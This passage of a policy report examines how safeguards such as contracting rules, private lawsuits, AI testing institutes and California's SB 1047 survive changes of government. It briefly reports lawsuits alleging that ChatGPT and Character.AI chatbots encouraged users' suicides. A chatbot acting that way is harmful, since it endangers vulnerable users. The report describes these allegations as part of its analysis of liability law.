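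The assessors contributed little to the program's survival through two changes of party in the White House. They had earned little from it before 2025, and they couldn't stop the revision that removed most of their expected customers. The program had support from officials in both parties, who wanted to keep weapons designs from foreign spies, and Congress had told the Pentagon in 2019 to set up a framework for contractors' cybersecurity. Katie Arrington, who had led the program in Trump's first term, also returned to a senior post in 2025. The revision itself helped because it gave thousands of small companies less reason to oppose the program.

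The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule that protects the government from the models it buys, for example by requiring tests for hidden backdoors or protection of model weights against foreign theft. If the Pentagon wanted these protections for itself, it would have a reason to keep the rule under either party, but much less reason to keep a rule that protects only the public.

### Affirmative action by contract

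Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965, lasted 59 years even though it protected contractors' workers rather than the government itself. It barred federal contractors from racial discrimination and required affirmative action, which came to include written plans with numerical hiring goals. By the end, the contractors it covered employed about a fifth of American workers.

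Companies hired personnel specialists to write the plans and deal with federal inspectors. The sociologists Erin Kelly and Frank Dobbin argued in 1998 that these specialists kept the programs going after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. The specialists told their employers that the programs made hiring more efficient, and later renamed much of the work "diversity management."

In 1985 Reagan's Justice Department drafted a new order to end the numerical goals. The National Association of Manufacturers and the labor secretary, Bill Brock, supported keeping them. Of 128 heads of large companies who answered a *Fortune* survey, 122 said they would keep using numerical goals whatever the government did. Large employers already had the staff and procedures in place, and they feared that dropping the goals would expose them to discrimination lawsuits. Reagan never signed the order.

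That survey shows strong support among employers, but the support has a weakness, because a company that will keep its program without the rule doesn't need the rule. The economist Conrad Miller found in 2017 that the Black share of a contractor's workforce kept growing even after the company stopped being a federal contractor. This is good evidence that a purchasing rule can permanently change practices, but it also means that employers may lose very little if the rule is repealed.

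On January 21, 2025, Trump revoked the order, and business groups defended it far less than they had in 1985. Some large companies were already cutting their diversity programs. The Supreme Court had struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023, so programs that had once protected employers against lawsuits now seemed likely to attract them. The main association of personnel managers had dropped the word "equity" from its diversity work in 2024. The profession could find other work, and no one in the cabinet was defending the order as Brock had.

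Trump's new order used the same purchasing power for the opposite purpose. Contractors must now certify that they run no diversity programs that violate discrimination law, and agree that their compliance is material under the False Claims Act. An employee can therefore become a whistleblower against the kind of program the government once required. A later president could reverse the purpose of an AI clause in the same way, as the rules on "unbiased" AI suggest.

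The personnel managers' defense didn't always serve the order's purpose either. In a 2006 study of 708 workplaces over three decades, Alexandra Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that diversity training, which the profession had spread widely, did little to bring women and Black people into management. Making particular staff responsible for results did more. Compliance staff at AI companies might likewise defend training courses and paperwork more firmly than a test that could delay a product.

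Congress never wrote the 1965 order's requirements into law, even in the 1980s, when large employers supported them. In the 1970s it had passed laws imposing similar duties toward veterans and disabled workers, and those duties survived when the order was revoked in 2025. The laws may not be the only reason, since veterans also have strong organizations. If suppliers ever come to support an AI purchasing rule, its defenders should ask Congress to write it into law then, before the suppliers' interests change.

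## Private lawsuits and the lawyers who bring them

A safeguard that Congress has written into law can still fail if officials stop enforcing it. Legislators can guard against this with a private right of action, which lets private parties sue over violations. A new president can tell the Justice Department to drop its cases but cannot order private lawyers to drop theirs.

In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to cases about "disparate impact," in which a neutral-looking policy hurts one racial group more than another. Workers could still bring such cases themselves, because the order didn't change the civil rights statute. The day after the order, the law professor Samuel Bagenstos used it to introduce his essay *Why We Need Plaintiffs' Lawyers*.

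In *Public Regulation and Private Lawsuits* (2007), the political scientist Sean Farhang used data from 1887 to 2004 and found that Congress encouraged private suits more when it was in conflict with the president. Party conflict is only an indirect sign of distrust, but the finding fits the period after 1968, when Democrats usually controlled at least one chamber of Congress and Republicans usually held the presidency. In *Rights and Retrenchment in the Trump Era* (2018), Stephen Burbank and Farhang describe private enforcement as insurance against a president who won't carry out Congress's will.

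### How a compromise created a profession

The best-known private right of action began as a concession to business. When Congress debated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, civil rights groups wanted a strong federal agency to punish job discrimination. Conservative Republicans, whose votes the bill needed, feared such an agency and insisted on private lawsuits instead. The civil rights groups were bitterly disappointed, according to *Litigation and Reform* (Farhang 2011). But they secured a "fee shifting" clause, which let workers who won recover their lawyers' fees from the employer. Without it, a worker with a small claim could win and still lose money, because each side in most American lawsuits pays its own lawyer.

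The fees attracted lawyers. Job discrimination suits rose from about 400 to 4,000 a year in the first half of the 1970s. One study found that the number of private firms spending at least a quarter of their time on law reform, in areas such as civil rights and the environment, grew from 2 in 1967 to 55 in 1975. Civil rights groups changed their minds about private suits and lobbied to add fee shifting to other laws.

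Private suits under federal statutes rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 29 in 1996. Fee shifting can't explain the whole increase, because Congress was also creating new rights to sue over. But the growth in specialist firms is a clear case of a policy creating a group that could defend it.

### Where later cutbacks succeeded

The Reagan administration tried to limit the fees that lawyers could recover, but gave up when it concluded that the public saw the effort as an attack on civil rights. Burbank and Farhang counted 500 bills between 1973 and 2014 that would have discouraged private suits. Congress passed 11, and they consider only three of those significant. The low count is weak evidence by itself, because few bills of any kind become law. Stronger evidence is that Republicans, who sponsored most of these bills, passed so few even after they won both chambers in 1994.

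Opponents of private suits did much better at the Supreme Court. Burbank and Farhang examined 369 of its decisions on matters such as who may sue and what they can recover. By 2014, the side favoring private enforcement was losing an estimated 86 percent of cases with at least one dissent. They point out that five justices can change the law without facing voters, whereas a bill must pass both chambers and usually overcome a Senate filibuster.

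Congress can quickly undo a protection that is only an agency rule. In 2017 it canceled a regulation that would have stopped banks from using arbitration clauses to block class actions, in which many people sue together. The Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Mike Pence broke the tie. If the protection had been in a statute, a filibuster would probably have saved it.

### What a case is worth to a lawyer

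Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of what they recover and get nothing if they lose. Such a lawyer can estimate the profit from a case like this:

**Expected profit = chance of winning × damages × lawyer's share − costs**

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act shows how much a legislature can change the result. Since 2008, companies in the state have needed written consent to collect fingerprints or face scans. A victim can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. People have filed about 2,000 suits since roughly 2018, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois Senate advances changes to biometric privacy law after business groups split* (2024). In the largest settlement, Facebook paid $650 million.

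In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 against the restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work, holding that each scan was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. In August 2024 the state amended the law so that if a company repeatedly collects a person's fingerprint in the same way, that person is entitled to "at most, one recovery" (Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Governor Signs BIPA Amendment Into Law* (2024)).

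Suppose a company has 50 workers who each scan a finger four times a day for 250 days. A lawyer has a 50 percent chance of proving negligence, would take a third of the damages, and expects to spend $40,000 on the case.

| | One violation per scan | One recovery per person |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that count | 50,000 | 50 |
| Damages at $1,000 each | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Lawyer's third | $16.7 million | $16,667 |
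| After allowing for a 50 percent chance of losing | $8.3 million | $8,333 |
| Expected profit after costs | About $8.3 million | A loss of $31,667 |

The figures in the first column are upper limits, because a company with 50 workers could never pay $50 million. The second column leaves out fee shifting, which the Illinois law also provides. If a court would award the winning lawyer $100,000 in fees instead of a share of the damages, the expected profit would be half of that, $50,000, minus $40,000, or $10,000. Fee shifting can therefore make small cases worth bringing even after a legislature cuts the damages.

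Large employers remain attractive targets. White Castle had estimated that, with damages counted per scan, it could owe up to $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. At $1,000 per worker, the amended law would cut that to $9.5 million. The company settled for about $9.4 million in 2024, which suggests that the per-scan figure mattered more as a threat than as a sum anyone expected to collect.

### Who fought over the Illinois amendment

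The amendment split business groups. FastDemocracy's *BIPA-PROCEDURE-DAMAGES* lists the technology group TechNet among its supporters, while the state's chamber of commerce, retailers, manufacturers and truckers opposed it. These opponents wanted it to cut liability further. The chamber and several other groups refused to support a bill that didn't expressly cover pending lawsuits, according to Taft's *Illinois BIPA Reform*.

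The Illinois Trial Lawyers Association registered no position on the amendment, and the lawyers didn't publicly fight it, even though it was the first major cut to a law that had brought them 2,000 cases. The association may have accepted the amendment to keep the right to sue, or it may have bargained in private.

They did fight over the cases they already had. Plaintiffs' lawyers persuaded three federal trial judges that the new limit didn't apply to pending suits (Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026)). On April 1, 2026, a federal appeals court reversed those rulings. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, as the lawyer Libbie Canter explains in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Business groups thus won from judges what they had failed to get from legislators, much as Burbank and Farhang would predict.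 (Illinois's own Supreme Court could still read the amendment differently.)

The right to sue has lasted 18 years, and the consent requirement is still intact. But Democrats have controlled the Illinois legislature throughout, so the law has never been through a change of power like the one that ended Biden's AI order.

### Which AI laws let people sue

The main state laws on frontier models leave enforcement to attorneys general. The laws that let victims sue cover more familiar harms:

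| Law | Who can sue over a violation |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier models | The attorney general. Employees can sue only over retaliation for whistleblowing |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier models | The attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315, on frontier audits | The attorney general |
| Texas's 2025 AI act | The attorney general |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Anyone injured by a violation |
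| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, on voices and likenesses | Artists, and in some cases their record companies |

More laws of the second kind may follow. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes bills in several states that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves.

California's companion-chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots designed to meet users' social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that the chatbot is a machine. An injured user can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees.

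Lawyers were suing chatbot companies before that law existed. Megan Garcia, who later campaigned against the federal moratorium, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

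The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused the product. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits against the company over suicides and mental breakdowns. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that brought many of the chatbot cases, had started by suing social media companies, and its founder had made his career in asbestos litigation. Such lawyers can sue over a new kind of harm quickly because they already know how to find clients and pay for long cases.

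Most of these claims rest on general laws about negligence and defective products, so the lawyers would lose little if California repealed its chatbot law and much more if Congress overrode state liability law.

### The federal proposals

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would give these lawyers a federal law to sue under. Developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company using its system might have to pay instead (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

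Hawley's support is consistent with Burbank and Farhang's finding that Republicans tend to oppose private suits over business regulation but back them for socially conservative causes, such as restricting abortion. Protecting children from chatbots appeals to many of the same voters. Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act also included a duty of care for developers (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).

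Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do. It would leave state law in place, according to the National Law Review. The proposal would presumably cover an AI agent that broke into a company's network, so it is more relevant to frontier safety than the chatbot laws are. It would face the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House as the FRONTIER Act.

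Trahan's earlier draft with Jay Obernolte relied on civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers would earn nothing from penalties paid to the government, so those penalties would give them no reason to defend the law.

### What trial lawyers lobby for

Trial lawyers' groups have mostly lobbied to keep courts open to their clients and to increase the damages those clients can recover. In 2018 their national group, the American Association for Justice, pressed senators to restrict arbitration clauses in a self-driving car bill, and the bill died without a Senate vote. In 2022 Congress passed a law, with the association's support, that lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault avoid forced arbitration. The same year, California's trial lawyers used the threat of a ballot measure to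 win a higher cap on malpractice awards. Insurers had defended the original cap, which the state adopted 47 years earlier.

These groups would be strong allies against a federal law that gave AI developers immunity. They have less reason to care whether a developer must test its models, unless a failed or missing test helps them win cases. They also earn nothing when an accident is prevented, so they care more about liability than prevention.

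The interests of plaintiffs' lawyers could also conflict with those of a safeguard's other defenders. Insurers want limits on damages. The protection from lawsuits in early versions of California's SB 813 would have brought auditors more customers and left plaintiffs' lawyers with fewer cases. A designer who wants the support of all three groups may have to settle for making an audit count as evidence, as the bill's final version does.

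### Why catastrophes make poor cases

A law firm needs a steady supply of cases to pay its staff. Fingerprint scanners and chatbots lead to regular lawsuits, but a disaster that might happen once in fifty years doesn't. Lawyers would sue after such a disaster, but by then it would be too late to defend the rule that might have prevented it. The developer might also go bankrupt before it paid most of the victims.

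The victims would then have to prove what caused their injuries. Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model, a textbook and advice from a chemist to make a weapon. A court would probably ask whether the attack would have happened without the model, and the best evidence might be in chat records the developer had deleted. If the terrorist had used two companies' models, each company could blame the other.

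Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by letting people sue over the broken rule itself. If a law set damages of $10,000 for each day a developer failed to report a serious incident, a lawyer would have to prove only that the report was late. But to have standing in federal court, the plaintiff would also have to show a concrete injury, as car insurers could when they sued over airbags. After a credit bureau wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that 6,332 of them couldn't sue for damages over the flag because the bureau hadn't sent their files to anyone.

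State courts can be more generous to plaintiffs. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue under the biometric law without showing any injury beyond the violation. A state could write a similar rule for frontier developers, but its legislature would have to decide which residents are wronged when a safety report is missing. Allowing anyone to sue would be hard to defend, and the customers of a company that an AI agent had attacked would be a more natural group.

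Arbitration clauses are another obstacle for people who use AI products. By accepting a company's terms, users may give up the right to go to court or join a class action, and federal law prevents states from banning such clauses outright. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to send her family's case to arbitration. Congress could override these clauses, and the AI LEAD Act would make those that restrict where or how users sue unenforceable. Strangers hurt in a catastrophe could usually still sue because they never accepted the terms.

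### The case against private suits

Critics say private rights of action enrich lawyers without making anyone safer. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a center-left think tank, repeats the label "vigilante actions" for suits in which for-profit lawyers enforce AI law. It argues that fraud and deception using AI are already illegal and that state officials can act against them. The Illinois law partly supports this criticism. Facebook's settlement paid each claimant about $400 for a practice that had cost most of them no money, and the per-scan rule exposed employers to damages far out of proportion to the harm.

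A private right of action can also unite companies against a bill that many of them would otherwise accept. In 2024 Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a data privacy bill partly because it let residents sue, and the state senate failed to override him. That year, Illinois was still the only state whose residents could sue over the misuse of biometric data, sixteen years after it passed its law. Other states may have liked the rule but been put off by the lawsuits.

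In Texas, by contrast, only the attorney general can sue under the state's 2009 biometric law. In 2024 that office won $1.4 billion from Meta, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. Public enforcement can therefore be powerful, but Texas didn't file the case until 2022, 13 years after passing the law. Enforcement also depends on who holds the office. In November 2026 Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Texas and four other states, as Lau and colleagues report, and the new officials may choose different targets.

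Business opposition also varies. California's companion-chatbot law passed by wide margins even though it includes a private right of action, perhaps because it covers a narrow set of products. After the 2026 elections, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules and mandatory incident reporting.

The Clean Water Act of 1972 suggests a compromise for frontier safety. People affected by water pollution can sue a polluter, but they must first give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Penalties go to the Treasury, and the court can order the polluter to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. A similar AI law would let private enforcers sue when officials refused to act, with less incentive to sue over minor violations. But it would attract fewer lawyers than a law that gave them a share of large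 damages, so it would have fewer lawyers to defend it.

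## Government testing staff

The officials who ran Social Security protected and expanded it for decades, even though they worked for the president. A government office that tests AI models might be able to protect its own work too, although its staff would be less free than private lawyers to ignore a president's wishes.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explained how agencies gain autonomy in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of three US departments between 1862 and 1928. An agency has autonomy, in his sense, when politicians let it do what its officials think best, even though the politicians would prefer something else. The officials first become unusually good at something. People outside the agency come to rely on their work, and the agency gains a reputation for it. Politicians who interfere then face objections from those people and from the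 agency's allies in Congress. Carpenter stressed that the supporters must be varied, because an agency with only one kind of supporter tends to come under that group's control.

The Post Office began testing free mail delivery to farms in 1896. Farmers who had the service wanted to keep it, and others petitioned Congress for routes of their own. Congress made the service permanent in 1902.

Gifford Pinchot, who ran the Forest Service, built a similar following among scientists, conservation clubs and newspapers. But President Taft fired him in 1910 after Pinchot publicly attacked another member of the administration. The Forest Service survived his dismissal and still exists.

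### Why companies supported the AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute's staff test major new models before and after release. That October, a memo from Biden made the institute the government's main contact for developers that wanted such testing, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*.

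But no law required the institute to exist. In July 2024 more than 45 organizations asked Congress to pass one (Gastfriend 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). ITI, a technology trade group, and ARI, a safety group, followed with a second letter on October 21 (ITI and ARI 2024). This letter had the kind of varied support Carpenter had in mind. Its 66 signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation and several AI safety organizations.

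The duty to report test results to the government had no such supporters, although it came from the same administration and concerned the same models. Even the Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the reporting rule, signed the October letter.

The difference arose because developers had to hand over information under the reporting duty and got nothing back. The institute offered them free testing by people who could consult the government's weapons experts, and a developer could tell customers that the government had examined its model. Companies that sell abroad also wanted American officials to help shape international testing methods. The signatories warned Congress against "letting other countries write the rules."

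The institute also could not stop a release, so companies risked little by supporting it. A company might be less supportive if the same staff could block its next product.

Congress did not pass the law before its session ended. The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order because the order had never mentioned it and Congress had already given it money. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation had wrongly predicted, in a TechCrunch interview reposted by mesazona (2024), that a president who repealed the order "would dismantle" the institute.

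### Two new names and no permanent director

The institute had a difficult start under Trump. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the administration sent none of its staff to that month's AI summit in Paris. News outlets reported that NIST might dismiss nearly 500 recent hires, which would have hit a new office especially hard. NIST eventually dismissed about 70. It does not appear to have published how many staff the institute lost.

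In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards," according to the announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The institute had never had the power to limit them.

Much of the work continued. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants to write the center into law, said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It also took on work the new administration valued, such as comparing the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones. Later it agreed, according to NIST's news page, to help test AI systems that the General Services Administration offers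 to federal agencies, which gave it a client inside the government.

In 2026 the White House took more direct control, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes. In April it removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. (The center's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released on June 16, so the halt may have come late that month or had exceptions.)

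The center also had little say in the year's biggest decisions. It seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to it, but Transformer reports that the president's advisers and several business leaders had far more influence over what happened.

By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Burns's successor had resigned, and the head of NIST was filling in as director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Critics feared political interference with the center's findings, while others hoped being closer to the president would bring it more money.

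CAISI needed more money, but Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July that the center could use more (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*), and OpenAI also asked for more. The center's supporters could evidently keep it open but had not managed to expand it.

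Kratsios also said he wanted experts to come to the center for "tours of duty," since companies pay far more. That may be the only practical way to hire them. But someone who plans to leave after two years has less reason to build support in Congress, which Social Security's officials spent a decade doing.

### What a law would add

Several members of Congress have tried again to give the center a legal basis. Four senators, two from each party, introduced a bill in February 2026 (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, which would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).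 An authorization only sets a target, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The full House had not voted on the bill by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the wider AI package, which included $100 million a year for the center, before Democrats took over on January 3 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

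The version that went to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have prevented surprisingly little of what happened to the center in 2026:

| What the administration did | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Removed the director after four days | No. The commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
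| Stopped the center from publishing assessments | No. The director "may" publish them but doesn't have to |
| Left the center out of major decisions | Partly. The director would have to be included in White House discussions of AI policy, but nobody would have to take the director's advice |
| Could have closed the center at any time | Yes, because closing it would take another law |

Even the protection against closure would expire after five years. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the center would need a new law by December 2031, under a president who takes office in 2029.

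The bill would also keep the center acceptable to developers. Testing would stay voluntary, the center would have no power to regulate, and no federal or state agency could use information a company shared with the center to regulate the activity that information concerned. The last provision would make the center less useful to states with frontier safety laws.

Members of Congress who want mandatory testing may assign it to a different agency. A bill introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). If the bill passed, the center could lose its claim to expertise that no other agency has. The draft bill that would have let the center license private auditors would have strengthened its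 position by giving it a job that an entire industry depended on.

The center does have new allies. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings on why the center stopped publishing, but they can't appoint its director.

### The British institute and New York's office

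Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in the same month as the American one, under a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Like the American institute, it was not established by law. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

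The British institute has done much better since then. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff as the American center and almost six times the budget. The Associated Press reports that its budget is eight times as large. The two budget figures are compatible because Transformer includes about $5 million from a government loan in the American center's budget. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

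The money has helped the British institute build the reputation Carpenter described. OpenAI and Anthropic both list weaknesses it found in their 2026 models, but none found by the American center. The British institute also works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

This does not show that the institute could survive a hostile government, because Labour had promised stricter AI regulation than the Conservatives and had good reason to keep it. The British case is better evidence that a testing office can become hard to replace if a friendly government funds it generously in its first few years. The American institute had only 14 months before Trump returned.

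New York's RAISE Act goes further by creating an oversight office in law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that the office would sit within the state's Department of Financial Services, assess large frontier developers and report every year. A later governor couldn't abolish the office by executive order, and the department already supervises banks and insurers. But the act takes effect only in January 2027, so the office has no record yet. Congress could also take away much of its work, as the draft federal law of June 2026 would have done by replacing New York's frontier rules with national ones.

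### When protected funding was not enough

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had far stronger legal protection than any AI testing office. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Congress let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, so that it wouldn't depend on the yearly budget. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

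The bureau's funding was vulnerable because its director decides how much to request. In February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, the bureau's acting head. Vought told staff to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees. The bureau also dropped many of its lawsuits against financial companies. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding nearly in half.

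The employees' union and consumer groups sued, and courts blocked most of the dismissals for the rest of the year. The union could argue that closing the bureau was illegal because Congress had required the bureau to perform certain duties. The staff of an office without legally required duties would have had a much weaker case.

The law therefore saved many of the jobs, but judges could do little to make the bureau's leaders investigate a bank. Protected funding shielded the bureau from a hostile Congress as long as the director wanted to spend the money, but not from a president who could choose the director. An AI testing office with its own source of money would have the same problem unless the law fixed the amount or protected the director from dismissal, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could fire the bureau's director at will.

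### Whether the American institute survived

The American center's new names count against its durability only if its work has changed too. The work has changed in some ways and not in others:

| | Late 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of American models | Voluntary, with two developers | Voluntary, with more developers |
| Risks covered | Safety, security and trustworthiness | "Demonstrable risks" to security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
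| Results | Staff published reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models | The administration has stopped the reports |
| Work abroad | Helping to found a network of safety institutes | Joint work with Britain, and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies |
| Leadership | A director appointed in early 2024 | An acting director |

The testing has continued, and the agency has kept some of its staff's expertise. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who joined in April 2024, was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026. This matters a good deal because a later president who wanted stricter rules could start with people who already knew how to test frontier models. Building that team from scratch might take years.

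Testing reduces harm, however, only if somebody acts on the results. The center has lasted as an advisory service for developers, who still receive its findings and may fix the problems, so some of the benefit remains. But it is not yet an independent check on them, because customers, insurers and state officials can't respond to reports they never see, and the president's advisers have felt free to ignore the center.

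## How safeguards organize their opponents

Unlike the government's testing office, a safeguard that can block a model's release or impose heavy fines gives developers a reason to organize against it. The organizations they build to do so may outlast the safeguard.

In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways in which a policy can undermine itself:

- Organized groups suffer losses they didn't expect when the policy passed.
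- Politicians exploit voters' dislike of losses. People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining something of equal value, so a politician can win support by pointing out what a policy takes away.
- The menu of alternatives grows. Opponents who could once only demand repeal can now offer a replacement.

Congress ran into the first two problems after it extended Medicare in 1988 to cover catastrophic medical costs. Better-off older people had to pay a surtax of up to $800 a year, and many of them already had private insurance for the same costs. AARP had backed the law, but its members were among the protesters, and Congress repealed most of the law in 1989.

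Leah Stokes, who studied clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio, calls the uncertainty behind such surprises the "fog of enactment." UCSB Political Science defines the term as the gap between what people expected of a policy and what it did. A company that underestimates a law's cost may let it pass and attack it later. Ohio's legislature adopted a clean-energy requirement almost unanimously in 2008, froze it in 2014 and weakened it in 2019. Surprise may not explain all of that, since some companies may have known the cost in 2008 but lacked the votes to block it.

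### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, provoked a national fight before any company had spent money complying with it. According to Fortune (2024), it would have been the first US law to require companies building large AI models to test them for safety.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a computing cost above $100 million. Both conditions had to hold, so a small company would have stayed exempt even after computing became cheap enough for it to pass the first one. A developer of a covered model had duties at each stage:

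1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.
3. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
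4. Afterwards, it had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, have a senior officer sign a yearly statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The third duty went well beyond Biden's order, which had required only reports.

If a violation caused injury, theft or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The limits were $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model, ten times the fines in Illinois's 2026 audit law, and $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

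The bill also required cloud companies, a second well-organized industry, to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. It offered researchers and start-ups only a plan for a public computing cluster, which would not go ahead unless legislators later funded it.

### The amendments

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" and said the subject should be left to the federal government (CalChamber 2024). It objected in particular to requiring developers to determine that a model was safe before they began training it.

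Wiener amended the bill heavily on August 15. The table draws on TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), and the campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False statements to the state | Criminal penalties for perjury | Civil penalties only |
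| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A board inside an existing agency |
| People who modify an open model | Possible duties as developers | Exempt if they spend less than $10 million on fine-tuning |
| Specific tests | Described before training | Recorded before release |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations |

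Only the last change made the bill stricter. Wiener said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders." The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass.

The amendments divided the frontier developers. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it wasn't certain of this. OpenAI remained opposed and argued for national rules instead.

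### Who argued what

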